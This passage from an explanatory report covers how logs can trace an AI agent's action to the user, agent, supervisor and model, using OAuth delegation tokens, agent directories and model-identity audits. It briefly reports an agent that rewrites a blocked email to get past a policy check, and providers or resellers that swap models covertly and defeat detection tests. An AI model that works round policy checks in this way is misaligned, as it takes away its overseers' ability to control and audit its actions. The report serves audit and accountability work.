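5. The agent presents the new token to the database, which checks the signature and expiry time, returns the contact details and writes a log entry.

The new token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.brokerage.example",
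  "aud": "client-database",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-desk-7" },
  "scope": "clients.read",
  "exp": 1772532600,
  "jti": "8c1f"
}
```

Each line is a "claim". The sub (subject) claim contains Dana's code, and the act (actor) claim contains the agent's. The other claims give the server that issued the token, the service it is for, the permitted action, the expiry time and a serial number. The expiry time is in seconds since the start of 1970 and works out as 10:10 UTC on 3 March 2026. The database could then write this log entry:

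```
2026-03-03 10:07:12 | read client INS001 | user: dana | agent: agent-desk-7 | token: 8c1f
```

If the authorisation server records the tokens it issues, an investigator can use the token's serial number to find out when the server issued it and what the agent requested.

Someone has to configure the database to copy both codes into its log. If it copies only the subject, the entry shows "user: dana", just as it did when the agent used Dana's password. Older systems may not be able to read the token. South suggests putting a gateway in front of them that accepts the token and swaps it for the kind of key the old system expects. The gateway's log then contains both codes, but the old system's log may contain only the key.

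The standard also allows tokens that leave the agent out. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation: the agent is indistinguishable from Dana within the rights the token grants. The actor token is optional, the server decides whether to issue a token with both codes, and the standard's first worked example has no actor token. A company can therefore truthfully say that its agents use OAuth token exchange even if its logs show only Dana.

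| How the agent gets in | What the log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's password | dana | That an agent acted |
| Shared key | svc-agents | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Impersonation token | dana | That an agent acted |
| Delegation token | dana, agent-desk-7 | Who answers for the agent |

### When one agent calls another

Suppose agent-desk-7 passes the job to agent-clients-2, which specialises in client records. Agent-clients-2 exchanges the token again, and the server can put one act claim inside another:

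```
"sub": "dana",
"act": {
  "sub": "agent-clients-2",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-desk-7" }
}
```

Dana is still the subject, while the outer act claim identifies the agent acting now and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it.

Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request may consider only the token's top-level claims, such as Dana's code, and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". So if the brokerage had banned agent-desk-7 from client records, the database couldn't refuse this request on the grounds that agent-desk-7 appears in the inner claim. The brokerage would have to enforce the ban elsewhere, for example when agent-clients-2 asks the authorisation server for the new token. The database can still log the earlier agents, and an investigator can use them as leads.

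The inner claims are weaker evidence than they look. The server signs the finished token, but the standard doesn't require agent-desk-7 to sign anything confirming that it handed over the job, so an investigator has to trust that every server along the way copied the earlier entries correctly. The standard also doesn't specify how to record an agent that exchanges a token several times, so one server might list that agent three times and another only once.

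Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving or checking a delegation path across several exchanges. Their six proposed options include declaring the whole path, part of it or only the current actor, and some add verification. Their paper is a draft and expires on 17 December 2026 unless they update it.

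McGuinness (2026) notes in another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards don't represent delegated actors consistently across token types or classify what type of thing an actor is, so the identifier agent-clients-2 could belong to an AI agent, an ordinary program or a person. South also mentions that a token might hold the agent's identifier in either the act claim or the azp claim, so a log that copies only one of them could miss it.

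Cancelling a token can also leave a misleading record. The exchange happens once, and the standard doesn't require a server to cancel the new token when someone cancels the old one. If the brokerage cancels Dana's token at 10:05, agent-clients-2 may still be able to read client records until 10:10, and the log will still list Dana as the user. South considers cancellation across a chain of agents largely unsolved and suggests limiting each token to a fixed number of operations to reduce the damage from a late cancellation.

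Some newer tokens, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder create a more restricted version without contacting the server that issued the original. This suits large groups of agents that need to delegate work quickly. But the issuing server then has no record of those delegations, so the service that receives the final token has to log the whole chain for it to be available later.

### Shared agents and agents that use a browser

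A token has one subject, but some agents work for a group. If Dana and Lee both give instructions to an agent in a team chat, it isn't obvious whose code belongs in the sub claim. South found that no popular protocol supports shared agents. The brokerage could issue a separate token for each instruction, but the agent might still combine Dana's question with something it looked up for Lee.

Agents that operate a web browser don't use tokens. They click buttons and fill in forms on pages where the user has already logged in, and South says that telling their actions apart from the user's is nearly impossible. The website's log will show Dana, and the company running the agent may be the only one with a record of which clicks were the agent's.

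### Does a token cover the whole run?

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., January 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, with three linked tokens for AI agents. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token refers to both and records what the user has authorised. The paper also proposes turning instructions in ordinary language into access rules. If Dana wrote "find the fund's phone number but don't change anything", the system would give the agent read-only access.

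The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper, edited by South, argues that delegation should replace impersonation. It recommends that the component that checks an agent's token log both the person who authorised each action and the particular agent that carried it out.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) object in *Auditable Agents* that the January proposal covers only the moment of authorisation, not the whole run. In one of their examples, an agent reads customer records and tries to send an email, which a policy check blocks. The agent changes the email and tries again, and a human approves it. If the log contains only the database query and the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did its job properly or got round the policy. The delegation token could be the same in either case.

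They are right about what a token records, but the October paper partly answers their objection by recommending that authorisation decisions and agent actions be logged as well. It also describes how an agent can pause and ask the user to approve a sensitive step on another device, which leaves a record of each decision. If Dana approves a specific email, that record connects Dana to the email much more closely than a token that allowed the agent to send any email for ten minutes. But this only works if the agent asks rarely. South gives the example of an agent that makes hundreds of changes to an advertising budget in seconds, and warns that people who face a stream of requests will approve them without reading.

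Nian and colleagues' tests concern recording and reconstructing runs, so they don't measure how often delegation tokens leave gaps. The most relevant test used Aegis, a program that intercepts each action before it happens and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human. Aegis works with 14 frameworks for building agents. It blocked all 48 attacks the researchers prepared and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless actions (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, far less than the second or more a model typically takes to respond.

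Aegis also signs its records and links each one to the one before, so nobody can change an old entry undetected. The records show what the agent did, including its arguments and results, and whether Aegis allowed it. They identify the agent that made the call and its session, but not the full chain of agents and people behind the call. A delegation token could provide some of that missing information, so the two methods work better together.

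In another test, which dealt with lost logs, the researchers hid a statistical signal in each agent's wording so that someone with the right key could work out which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, this method correctly attributed about 82% to 87% of the text. In a harder test, after the researchers removed every agent identifier, it scored about 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. That is too low to support an accusation, and even a correct match identifies only an agent, not a person.

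Nian and colleagues also scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. About 64% of the weaknesses involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. This is indirect evidence about logs, though it is reasonable to doubt the records of a system that will run whatever text it receives. They acknowledge that they built the tools behind all three tests and haven't fully audited any single system.

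### The person who answers for the agent

Dana is the human named in all of these records because Dana asked for the work. Maria, who runs the desk and supervises the agent, doesn't appear. The token exchange standard has no claim for a supervisor, and putting Maria in the sub claim would make the record false because she didn't request anything.

Baron's survey suggests that the user who starts an agent is rarely held responsible for what it does. Of the respondents, 28% said that responsibility for an agent's unintended actions most often falls on security or IT, 25% said development or engineering, and 18% said the business or product owner. Only 6% said the user who had started the agent. Another 9% said several teams share responsibility, and 15% didn't know. Most of these answers are departments, so an investigator would still need to identify the responsible person.

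A company can record that name in a directory of its agents. Microsoft's directory, Entra Agent ID, has separate fields for owners and sponsors. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes owners as technical administrators who manage an agent's configuration and operations. Sponsors are accountable for the agent's purpose, for reviewing its access and for decisions such as when to retire it. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* states that nobody can create an agent identity without a sponsor, who must be a human user.

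At the brokerage, Lee might be the owner of agent-desk-7 and Maria its sponsor. If the agent leaked the pension fund's details, Lee could explain how it logged in, and Maria would have to explain why it had access to client records. The investigator would look up agent-desk-7 in the directory, where Microsoft shows an agent's owners, sponsors, permissions and sign-in logs together. The directory must also record who the sponsor was on the date of the action, in case it was someone else.

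The code in the log may be harder to interpret than agent-desk-7. Microsoft's activity logs for Graph, the interface through which programs reach its services, don't currently separate agents from other identities. A request from an agent identity appears as a request from an application, and a request from an agent with its own user account appears as a request from a user. An investigator has to combine these entries with the sign-in logs to find out which users are software, and could otherwise mistake an agent for an employee.

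A sponsor also might not be watching the agent, whereas CME's operator ID identifies whoever is monitoring a trading program at the time. The sponsor field helps show who allowed the agent to operate, but the brokerage needs a separate record of who could have stopped it at 10:07.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) proposes a broader system, the Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy. A company would keep a register of every AI identity, with its human owner, purpose, creation date, access rights and next review date. No agent could start work without a named owner, who would periodically confirm that it still needed its access. The agent's identifying code would appear in every log entry. The taxonomy's "owner" is closer to Microsoft's "sponsor" than to Microsoft's "owner", which could confuse anyone who combines the two systems.

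Kurtz and Krawiecka want owners to be accountable in practice, not just on paper. This is harder to check than to require, because a register can list an owner who has 300 agents and no time to look at any of them. Under their timetable, more than 90% of active AI identities should have named owners within about six months, so a company with 1,000 identities could meet the target with nearly 100 still unowned. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the timetable in a long-term study.

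A company directory doesn't help outsiders who can't access it. A vLEI role credential from the brokerage could prove to the pension fund that Maria had authority over the agent.

### Guidance from Singapore and the US

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to extend identity management to agents so that they can track each agent's behaviour and "establish who holds accountability for each agent". It also covers human accountability separately, which makes sense because giving an agent an ID does not make any particular person responsible for it.

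In the US, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. In February, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposes a project to work out how existing methods of identifying users and granting access apply to agents. It also requests public comment on how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. The paper sets no requirements, and in April Kurtz and Krawiecka still described authoritative US standards as forthcoming.

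### The one log that must identify people under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working, but for most high-risk systems the records don't have to identify anyone.

Article 12(3) makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in recorded camera footage with a database of suspects. For these systems, the log must include at least:

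- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that produced a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item exists because Article 14 normally forbids a deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. The log identifies the people who checked the match, but Article 12(3) doesn't require it to name the officer who ordered the search or anyone's supervisor.

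These duties don't start until 2 December 2027. Kurtz and Krawiecka give August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for this category. The duties won't affect the brokerage's agent, because looking up a phone number isn't biometric identification. The brokerage will have to decide for itself whether to record Dana and Maria.

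### How much should the log reveal about Dana?

An entry that identifies Dana also shows the brokerage what Dana was doing at 10:07. Ordinary database logs do this too, but an agent's log can reveal much more if it includes the user's instructions. Over a year, these might include half-formed ideas, complaints about a client and a question about sick leave. A log like this would also be attractive to thieves.

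South points out that the traceability an audit needs also lets someone build a detailed profile of a person. If every service the agent visits records the same code for Dana, someone with access to several logs could piece together Dana's working day. OpenID Connect already partly addresses this by letting a login server give each service a different code for the same user. Investigators can still connect the codes, but only through the login server.

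South also discusses cryptographic methods that would let an agent prove it has permission to see data, such as medical records, without revealing which agent it is. These methods protect privacy more strongly, but an auditor trying to find out which agent looked at a patient's file would need a way to reverse the protection. South considers it a significant challenge to combine these methods with existing standards and regulations.

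European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Kurtz and Krawiecka think this may conflict with how long companies keep audit logs and who can read them, and rate the conflict as moderate. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting text and encrypting it, but admit they haven't shown which of these methods leave a record good enough for an audit.

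The Consolidated Audit Trail suggests a reasonable compromise of putting a pseudonymous code in the log and keeping the name elsewhere. The brokerage could give Dana a code, restrict access to the register that links it to Dana, and record every lookup and its reason. The code should be random, because a scrambled staff number would be even easier to work out than a scrambled Social Security number.

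Recording Maria is much less intrusive. Her directory entry shows that she answers for agent-desk-7, but not what she did on a given day. Privacy is therefore a weak reason to leave the supervisor out of the log, even at a company that is careful about identifying users.

The hardest decision is how long to keep Dana's instructions. If the brokerage deletes the text after three months and keeps the codes for several years, an investigator a year later could still identify Dana, the agent and Maria, but would have to rely on Dana's memory of the request. That is probably acceptable for a phone number, but it is a poor arrangement for a €2 million payment, where the wording of the instruction may be the only evidence of whether the agent did what Dana asked.

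## How can a log entry show which model acted?

A log entry that leads to Dana, agent-desk-7 and Maria still doesn't show which AI model chose the agent's actions. An investigator may need to know, because the same agent can behave differently on a different model. Recording the model's name in the log isn't always enough, because the provider can change which model the name refers to.

### What a model name leaves open

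Most companies use a model through the provider's API, which lets their software send requests and get replies. Each reply depends partly on the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list other things that affect it, including the provider's own instructions to the model, misuse filters, software and hardware. Providers update these on their own schedules, often without changing the model's name.

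In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name did not change, so a log entry from that month that contains only "GPT-4o" could refer to either version.

Dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 are supposed to refer to one fixed version. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, four of them dated. Each reply included a code that OpenAI says identifies the setup that served the request. The steadiest dated name returned 37 different codes, and the undated gpt-4.1 returned 223. For every name, the most common code appeared in less than a fifth of the replies.

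A new code might mean that OpenAI changed the weights, or only that different machines answered. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers, so a customer can't tell which kind of change has happened. OpenAI has also marked the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

The deploying firm might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the firm's own examples. Or Lee might give agent-desk-7 new instructions on Monday and a tool for sending email on Tuesday, and the model name in the log would be the same all week. Similarly, a firm might keep REBAL02, the code that identifies the trading algorithm, while rewriting much of the program.

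### How Claude Fable 5 passed requests to another model

Anthropic launched its AI model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request to it. At launch, when they flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to copying the model's abilities into a rival, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said users would "be informed whenever this occurs" and put the frequency at fewer than 5% of sessions. It also warned that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

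Software that used the API could get the same information, but its developers had to collect it properly. Suppose agent-desk-7 asks Fable 5 to help fix the brokerage's login page, and a classifier mistakes this for hacking. Here are two ways the brokerage might log the call:

```
10 Jun 2026 14:02 | agent-desk-7 | model: claude-fable-5
10 Jun 2026 14:02 | agent-desk-7 | requested: claude-fable-5 | answered: claude-opus-4-8 | reply: msg_01Ab...
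```

The shorter line contains only the model that the brokerage's software requested, so it identifies the wrong one. The longer line also includes the model field from the API's reply, which identifies the model that answered. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, an Anthropic guide for developers, that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a different model answers.

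Their guide describes several other ways to get the log wrong:

- A classifier can interrupt Fable 5 partway through a reply. Opus 4.8 then continues from the unfinished text, so two models have written one reply, but the model field names only Opus 4.8.
- A reply normally contains a marker where the model changed. Later replies in the same conversation can go straight to Opus 4.8 without a marker, so software that only looks for markers will miss them.
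- When several agents work together, only the agent whose request a classifier blocked moves to Opus 4.8. If Calder's 200 invoice-checking agents ran on Fable 5, a few could be on Opus 4.8 while the rest stayed where they were.

Each reply's usage data lists the models that tried to answer, and that list is the reliable record. The brokerage should save it with each action. Dana might still not know about the switch, because the brokerage's software controls what she sees.

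Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not have logged, which limited its help with developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's documentation called the safeguard "not visible to the user". Fable 5 still answered, but less effectively. Anthropic listed methods that included altering the prompt and adjusting the model itself, and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Since no other model took over, the model field would presumably still have read claude-fable-5.

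After strong criticism, Anthropic apologised and, within days of the launch, announced that these requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8" (WinBuzzer, 2026). During that short period, a customer could have kept a perfect log and still not known which replies Anthropic had weakened.

The routing has changed since then. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for a time, and when it restored access, a new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic later sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. If an old log entry contains only "claude-fable-5", an investigator therefore has to work out which rules applied that day and which model would have handled the request under them.

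### Four codes that would pin the model down

A log entry would need more than a name to identify the model and its setup:

| Code | Who can produce it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated version name | The model provider | Whether anything behind the name has changed |
| Digest of the weights | Anyone who has the weights file | Whether the server was running that file |
| Digest of the instructions and settings | The deploying firm for its own, the provider for any it adds | What the instructions were, unless someone kept the text |
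| Provider's request number | The model provider | Everything, until the provider looks it up |

A hash function, like the one brokers use on tax numbers, calculates a short, fixed-length string called a digest from a file. Changing one number in a model's weights gives a completely different digest, so two files with the same digest are, for practical purposes, identical. Git, the software GitHub is built around, identifies each saved version of a program by a digest. Programmers can also name a version, but they can later move that name to another version.

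To calculate a digest, a computer has to read the whole file. If the brokerage uses Fable 5, it can't do this because the weights stay on servers it can't access. Anthropic could publish the digest for the brokerage to copy into its log, but the brokerage would have to trust that Anthropic had calculated it correctly and that the server was using that file. A published digest would still be useful, because Anthropic couldn't later give an auditor a different file and call it the June version.

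Anyone can download an open model, such as Meta's Llama, and calculate its digest. If the brokerage runs Llama on its own computers, it can log a digest that it has checked. If it rents Llama from a hosting company, it can calculate the digest of the published file but not of the file that the host loaded.

The brokerage can calculate a digest of its own instructions, tools and settings whichever model it uses. It has to put them in a fixed format first, since one extra space produces a different digest. It also has to keep the text, or an investigator could tell that Lee's instructions changed on Monday but not what changed.

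The request number lets the provider find its own record of the call, which may include routing that the customer never saw. Anthropic keeps the traffic for Fable 5 for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases, so an investigator who asks in September about a reply from June may have a valid number for a record that no longer exists.

### Testing a model by its replies

A customer can't inspect the weights, but can check whether a service replies the way the advertised model would. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each. The model varies its wording, so even an honest service won't return identical text. The auditor instead counts how many positions in two replies contain the same word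 or word fragment, and calculates:

```
distance = (average matches within the trusted copy's replies)
         + (average matches within the service's replies)
         - 2 x (average matches between the two groups)
```

If both groups of replies came from the same model, replies should match across the groups as often as within them, and the distance should be near zero. If the averages are 12 and 14 within the groups and 9 across them, the distance is 12 + 14 - (2 × 9) = 8. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 8 or more, the models probably differ.

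In simulations, this method detected compressed or watermarked copies of a model a median of 77.4% of the time. Compression here means storing the weights less precisely to save money, and the method was much weaker against the mildest compression. It always detected a swap for a different model, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four swaps.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove that a company had swapped the model, since compression or unusual settings could also cause one. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

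Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to defeat this test and several others. When a provider sent only 20% of requests to a compressed copy, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style also performed at chance, correctly distinguishing original from compressed versions about 50% of the time. A provider can easily defeat a test that asks the model its name by instructing it to give a different one. It can also recognise the questions from well-known benchmarks and send only those to the real model.

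Cai and colleagues got the strongest signal of which model was answering from the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, but providers can withhold these. They also found that honest services don't behave identically. On 100 prompts, with settings that should have removed all randomness, no service's replies exactly matched those of a copy that Cai and colleagues ran themselves.

The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models more cheaply or in countries where the official service isn't available. They found 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers. In late 2025 they checked eight models at each of three resellers with LLMmap, a program that compares replies to crafted questions with a library of known models, and 11 of the 24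 services failed the check.

In a trial where Zhang and colleagues knew which services had swapped models, LLMmap missed 5% of the swaps and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services. Gao and colleagues' test missed about 19% and wrongly flagged about 5%.

Some of the matches still deserve caution. LLMmap identified "GPT-5" at two resellers as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but the resellers' versions scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics contest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well as the original on standard tests. LLMmap may equally have picked the wrong name, since it can only choose from the models in its library.

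At all three resellers, LLMmap correctly recognised Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model answered only about 37% of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues think the resellers may have reduced the time the model had to reason. If so, the logs would have contained the right model name and, if anyone had calculated it, the right digest of the weights, so only a record of the settings would have explained the bad answers.

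### Newer tests and smaller swaps

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for providers that swap the model on only a few requests. The auditor collects 200 replies and uses the advertised model to measure how unlikely each one is. An honest provider's settings usually make all the replies slightly more or less likely, so the test first corrects for that, then counts the replies that are still very unlikely. In one version, more than 7 such replies out of 200 count as evidence of a swap.

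The test costs less than $0.16 in API charges plus a few minutes of computing. Mei and colleagues measured false alarms on 26 ordinary honest services, and the worst rate was 6.9%. They then mixed in replies from cheaper models, so that about 20 of the 200 came from a substitute. Here is how often the test caught this when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model:

| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
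|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

A swap for the previous version is therefore hard to catch, though that swap is a likely one under an old model name. The test can also flag a provider that hasn't swapped models. One service openly added its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

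In the same comparison, Gao and colleagues' test never detected a 10% swap on short replies. Neither did the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed to look like ordinary use so that providers wouldn't recognise it. The comparison is useful, but Mei and colleagues have a rival method and adapted both tests themselves. They also recalibrated the tests to tolerate many kinds of honest settings, which makes any test less sensitive.

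Mei and colleagues' test needs the weights of the advertised model, so it doesn't work for Fable 5. The test in *KBF* (2026) needs only the official API for comparison. It uses what a model can recall at the edge of its knowledge, and it caught all 155 swaps without flagging any of 16 honest controls. With 16 controls, though, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) compares a service's replies with its earlier ones, so the auditor doesn't need a trusted copy of the model. This method can show that something has changed, but not whether the service was running the advertised model to begin with.

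All these tests examine many replies from a service over a short period, so they can't show which model wrote the one reply that led agent-desk-7 to open a client's file last March. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few test questions daily or every few thousand requests, and keeping the raw replies. The brokerage could then show that the service had behaved normally just before and after the action. That is decent circumstantial evidence, but it would be weak if the provider swaps the model on one request in twenty.

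### Signed files, attested chips and proofs

Stronger evidence has to come from whoever runs the model. The simplest kind is a signed model file. The publisher calculates a digest of the file and signs it, and anyone who downloads the file can check the signature. This takes little work, because the publisher signs each version only once. A valid signature shows that the file came from the publisher and that nobody has altered it since, but not that a particular server used it to answer a particular request. This method suits a brokerage that runs its own copy of an open model.

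Hardware attestation connects the file to the server. The provider runs the model inside a protected area of a chip, which works roughly like this:

1. When the model starts, the chip calculates digests of the software and weights that it has loaded.
2. The chip signs a report of these digests with a key that the provider can't extract.
3. The report also vouches for a second key, which the protected software uses to sign each reply.
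4. The customer checks both signatures and compares the digests with the expected ones.

This partly solves the problem of closed models. The brokerage still couldn't calculate the digest of Fable 5's weights, but it could see whether the digest in June was the same as in May. If an outside auditor had examined the file and published its digest, the brokerage could also confirm that it was using the audited model.

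In 2025, Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed Llama-3-8B, a small model, on one Nvidia H100 chip. The protected version produced text 15.4% more slowly with one request at a time, but only 2.9% more slowly with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy provider works. The delay before the first word grew by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. These slowdowns are modest, but the largest models run across many chips, and a one-chip experiment doesn't show how much protecting all those chips would slow a model.

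Getting providers to adopt attestation may be the bigger obstacle. Ristea and Mavroudis pointed out in May 2026 that attestation at commercial scale would need specialised hardware, a lot of engineering and a key management system that AI services don't have yet. Customers would also have to trust the chip maker, and a provider that controlled the whole attestation system could still cheat.

With a cryptographic proof of inference, the provider would publish a digest of the weights and attach to each reply a mathematical proof that it came from those weights. The customer could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip. These proofs require a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. In 2025, Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial,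 and Ristea and Mavroudis treat these proofs as a subject of active research rather than something a customer can ask for today.

Neither method would show that the model behaved well or that the brokerage gave it sensible instructions. A provider could attest the digest of a badly configured model as easily as that of a good one.

### What the model's identity is good for

Suppose agent-desk-7 emails the pension fund's details to the wrong client. If the fault lies in the model, other companies' agents may be making the same mistake, and the model's identity shows which ones to check. If Opus 4.8 wrote the email but the entry named Fable 5, people would check the wrong deployments. A search by name can also miss affected deployments. Anthropic also sells the model underlying Fable 5, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of security organisations as Claude Mythos 5. A fault in the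 weights would probably affect both, and a digest of the weights would link them despite their different names.

The codes also help an investigator decide what to ask the model provider and what to ask the deploying firm. If the brokerage's digest of its instructions changed the day before the email, the investigator should start with Lee, who configures the agent. If the instructions were the same but the provider had pointed the model's name to a new version, the provider should explain what changed, and the brokerage should say whether it retested the agent. If nothing changed, the fault may have been there all along, or the model may have made a rare mistake that it wouldn't repeat.

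An investigator should look first at any change made just before a failure, though that change may not have caused it. To test this, the investigator could run the old and new versions many times on the same request and compare how often each sends the wrong email. This is possible only if the provider still offers the old version and the brokerage kept the exact instructions.

None of these codes identifies Maria. Kech (2026), who runs GLEIF, argues on its behalf in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* that identifiers for models don't address who is accountable for an agent. The brokerage still needs its directory of sponsors to find that person.

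## What happens when the identifiers are joined to explain one agent action?

To explain one agent action, an investigator usually needs codes for the firm, the agent, the model and the people involved. The registers used to look up these codes may belong to different companies.

Fennick, a chain of hardware shops, buys work gloves from Orrin, a wholesaler. On 3 November 2026 Rosa, who manages one of the shops, asks Fennick's purchasing agent, buyer-3, to reorder 400 pairs. Buyer-3 starts a sub-agent, sub-17, to place the order through Orrin's system. Orrin sells these gloves in cartons of 50 pairs, so sub-17 should order 8 cartons. It orders 400 cartons, and 20,000 pairs of gloves arrive two days later.

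### The records of both firms

Fennick's log has three lines about the order:

```
11:52:08 | request   | user: u-204    | agent: buyer-3  | task: T-881 | "400 pairs of work gloves"
11:58:31 | sub-agent | agent: buyer-3 | started: sub-17 | task: T-881 | model: stock-model | "order 400 of GL-9"
12:04:10 | order     | agent: sub-17  | sent: GL-9 x 400 | model: stock-model | reply: PO-5512
```

Orrin's log has one:

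```
12:04:11 | new order PO-5512 | key: k-31 | agent: sub-17 | GL-9 | 400 cartons
```

Orrin keeps a register of the firms that hold its API keys. Fennick keeps the registers of agents, staff and models.

| Register | Code | What it stands for | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | k-31 | Fennick | From 2 February 2026 |
| Agents | buyer-3 | Purchasing agent, supervisor Aisha | From 1 September 2026 |
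| Agents | sub-17 | Sub-agent of buyer-3 | 3 November, 11:58 to 12:06 |
| Staff | u-204 | Rosa | From 5 June 2023 |
| Staff | agent desk | Ben | 3 November, 08:00 to 16:00 |
| Models | stock-model | Version 5.1 | From 1 September 2026 |

The investigator starts with the order number on the delivery note, PO-5512. In Orrin's log, the number leads to the key k-31 and so to Fennick. In Fennick's log, it appears in the reply that sub-17 received. The agent register shows that buyer-3 started sub-17, and the task number leads back to Rosa's request. At 12:04, Ben was on the desk that watches Fennick's agents. Aisha answers for buyer-3, and the model was version 5.1.

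The codes identify everyone involved, but the text in the log explains the mistake. Rosa asked for "400 pairs". At 11:58 buyer-3 told sub-17 to "order 400 of GL-9", and Orrin's system counts GL-9 in cartons. Nian and colleagues distinguish a log that merely covers an action from one that lets an auditor reconstruct it. If Fennick had recorded only that sub-17 placed an order, every code would still lead to the right person, but nobody could tell where the word "pairs" was dropped.

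Suppose Fennick also requires a person to approve any order over £5,000. The gloves cost £40,000, and the log has no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues call such a rule "undecidable", because the record can't show whether anyone broke it. More log lines of the same kind wouldn't help. The lack of a recorded approval doesn't prove that nobody approved the order, since Ben might have clicked a button that leaves no trace in this log. Fennick would have to record "approval: none" when nobody approved an order, and the approver's code when somebody did.

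### Looking up each code as of 12:04

Suppose the investigator does this work on 1 December, and Fennick and Orrin overwrite their registers whenever something changes. Here is what the same codes would return:

| Code | Correct answer for 3 November, 12:04 | Answer from the register on 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| k-31 | Fennick | No result, because Fennick has replaced the key |
| sub-17 | Started by buyer-3 | Started by the invoice agent that morning |
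| buyer-3 | Supervisor Aisha | Supervisor Tomas, who took over in mid-November |
| agent desk | Ben | Chloe |
| stock-model | Version 5.1 | Version 5.3 |

Every answer in the right-hand column is correct for 1 December, but none of them helps explain the glove order. The missing key does the least harm because the investigator can see that something is wrong. The other four answers look valid, and two of them would send the investigator to people who had nothing to do with the gloves.

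The registers therefore need to add a new row for each change and keep the old row, with the times when it started and stopped being true. The periods should not overlap, so that an action at exactly noon belongs to only one shift.

Even dated rows don't protect against later edits. Suppose that on 5 November, when the lorry arrives, Ben changes the staff register to show Chloe on the desk two days earlier. A look-up as of 12:04 would now return Chloe. To catch this, the register must also record when each entry was made. The investigator could then see that the register listed Ben for 12:04 until the edit on 5 November, and ask why he changed it.

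The two firms' clocks also need to match. If Orrin's clock runs five minutes slow, its log records the order at 11:59. That makes no difference here, but it would if something had changed at noon.

### Changing one fact at a time

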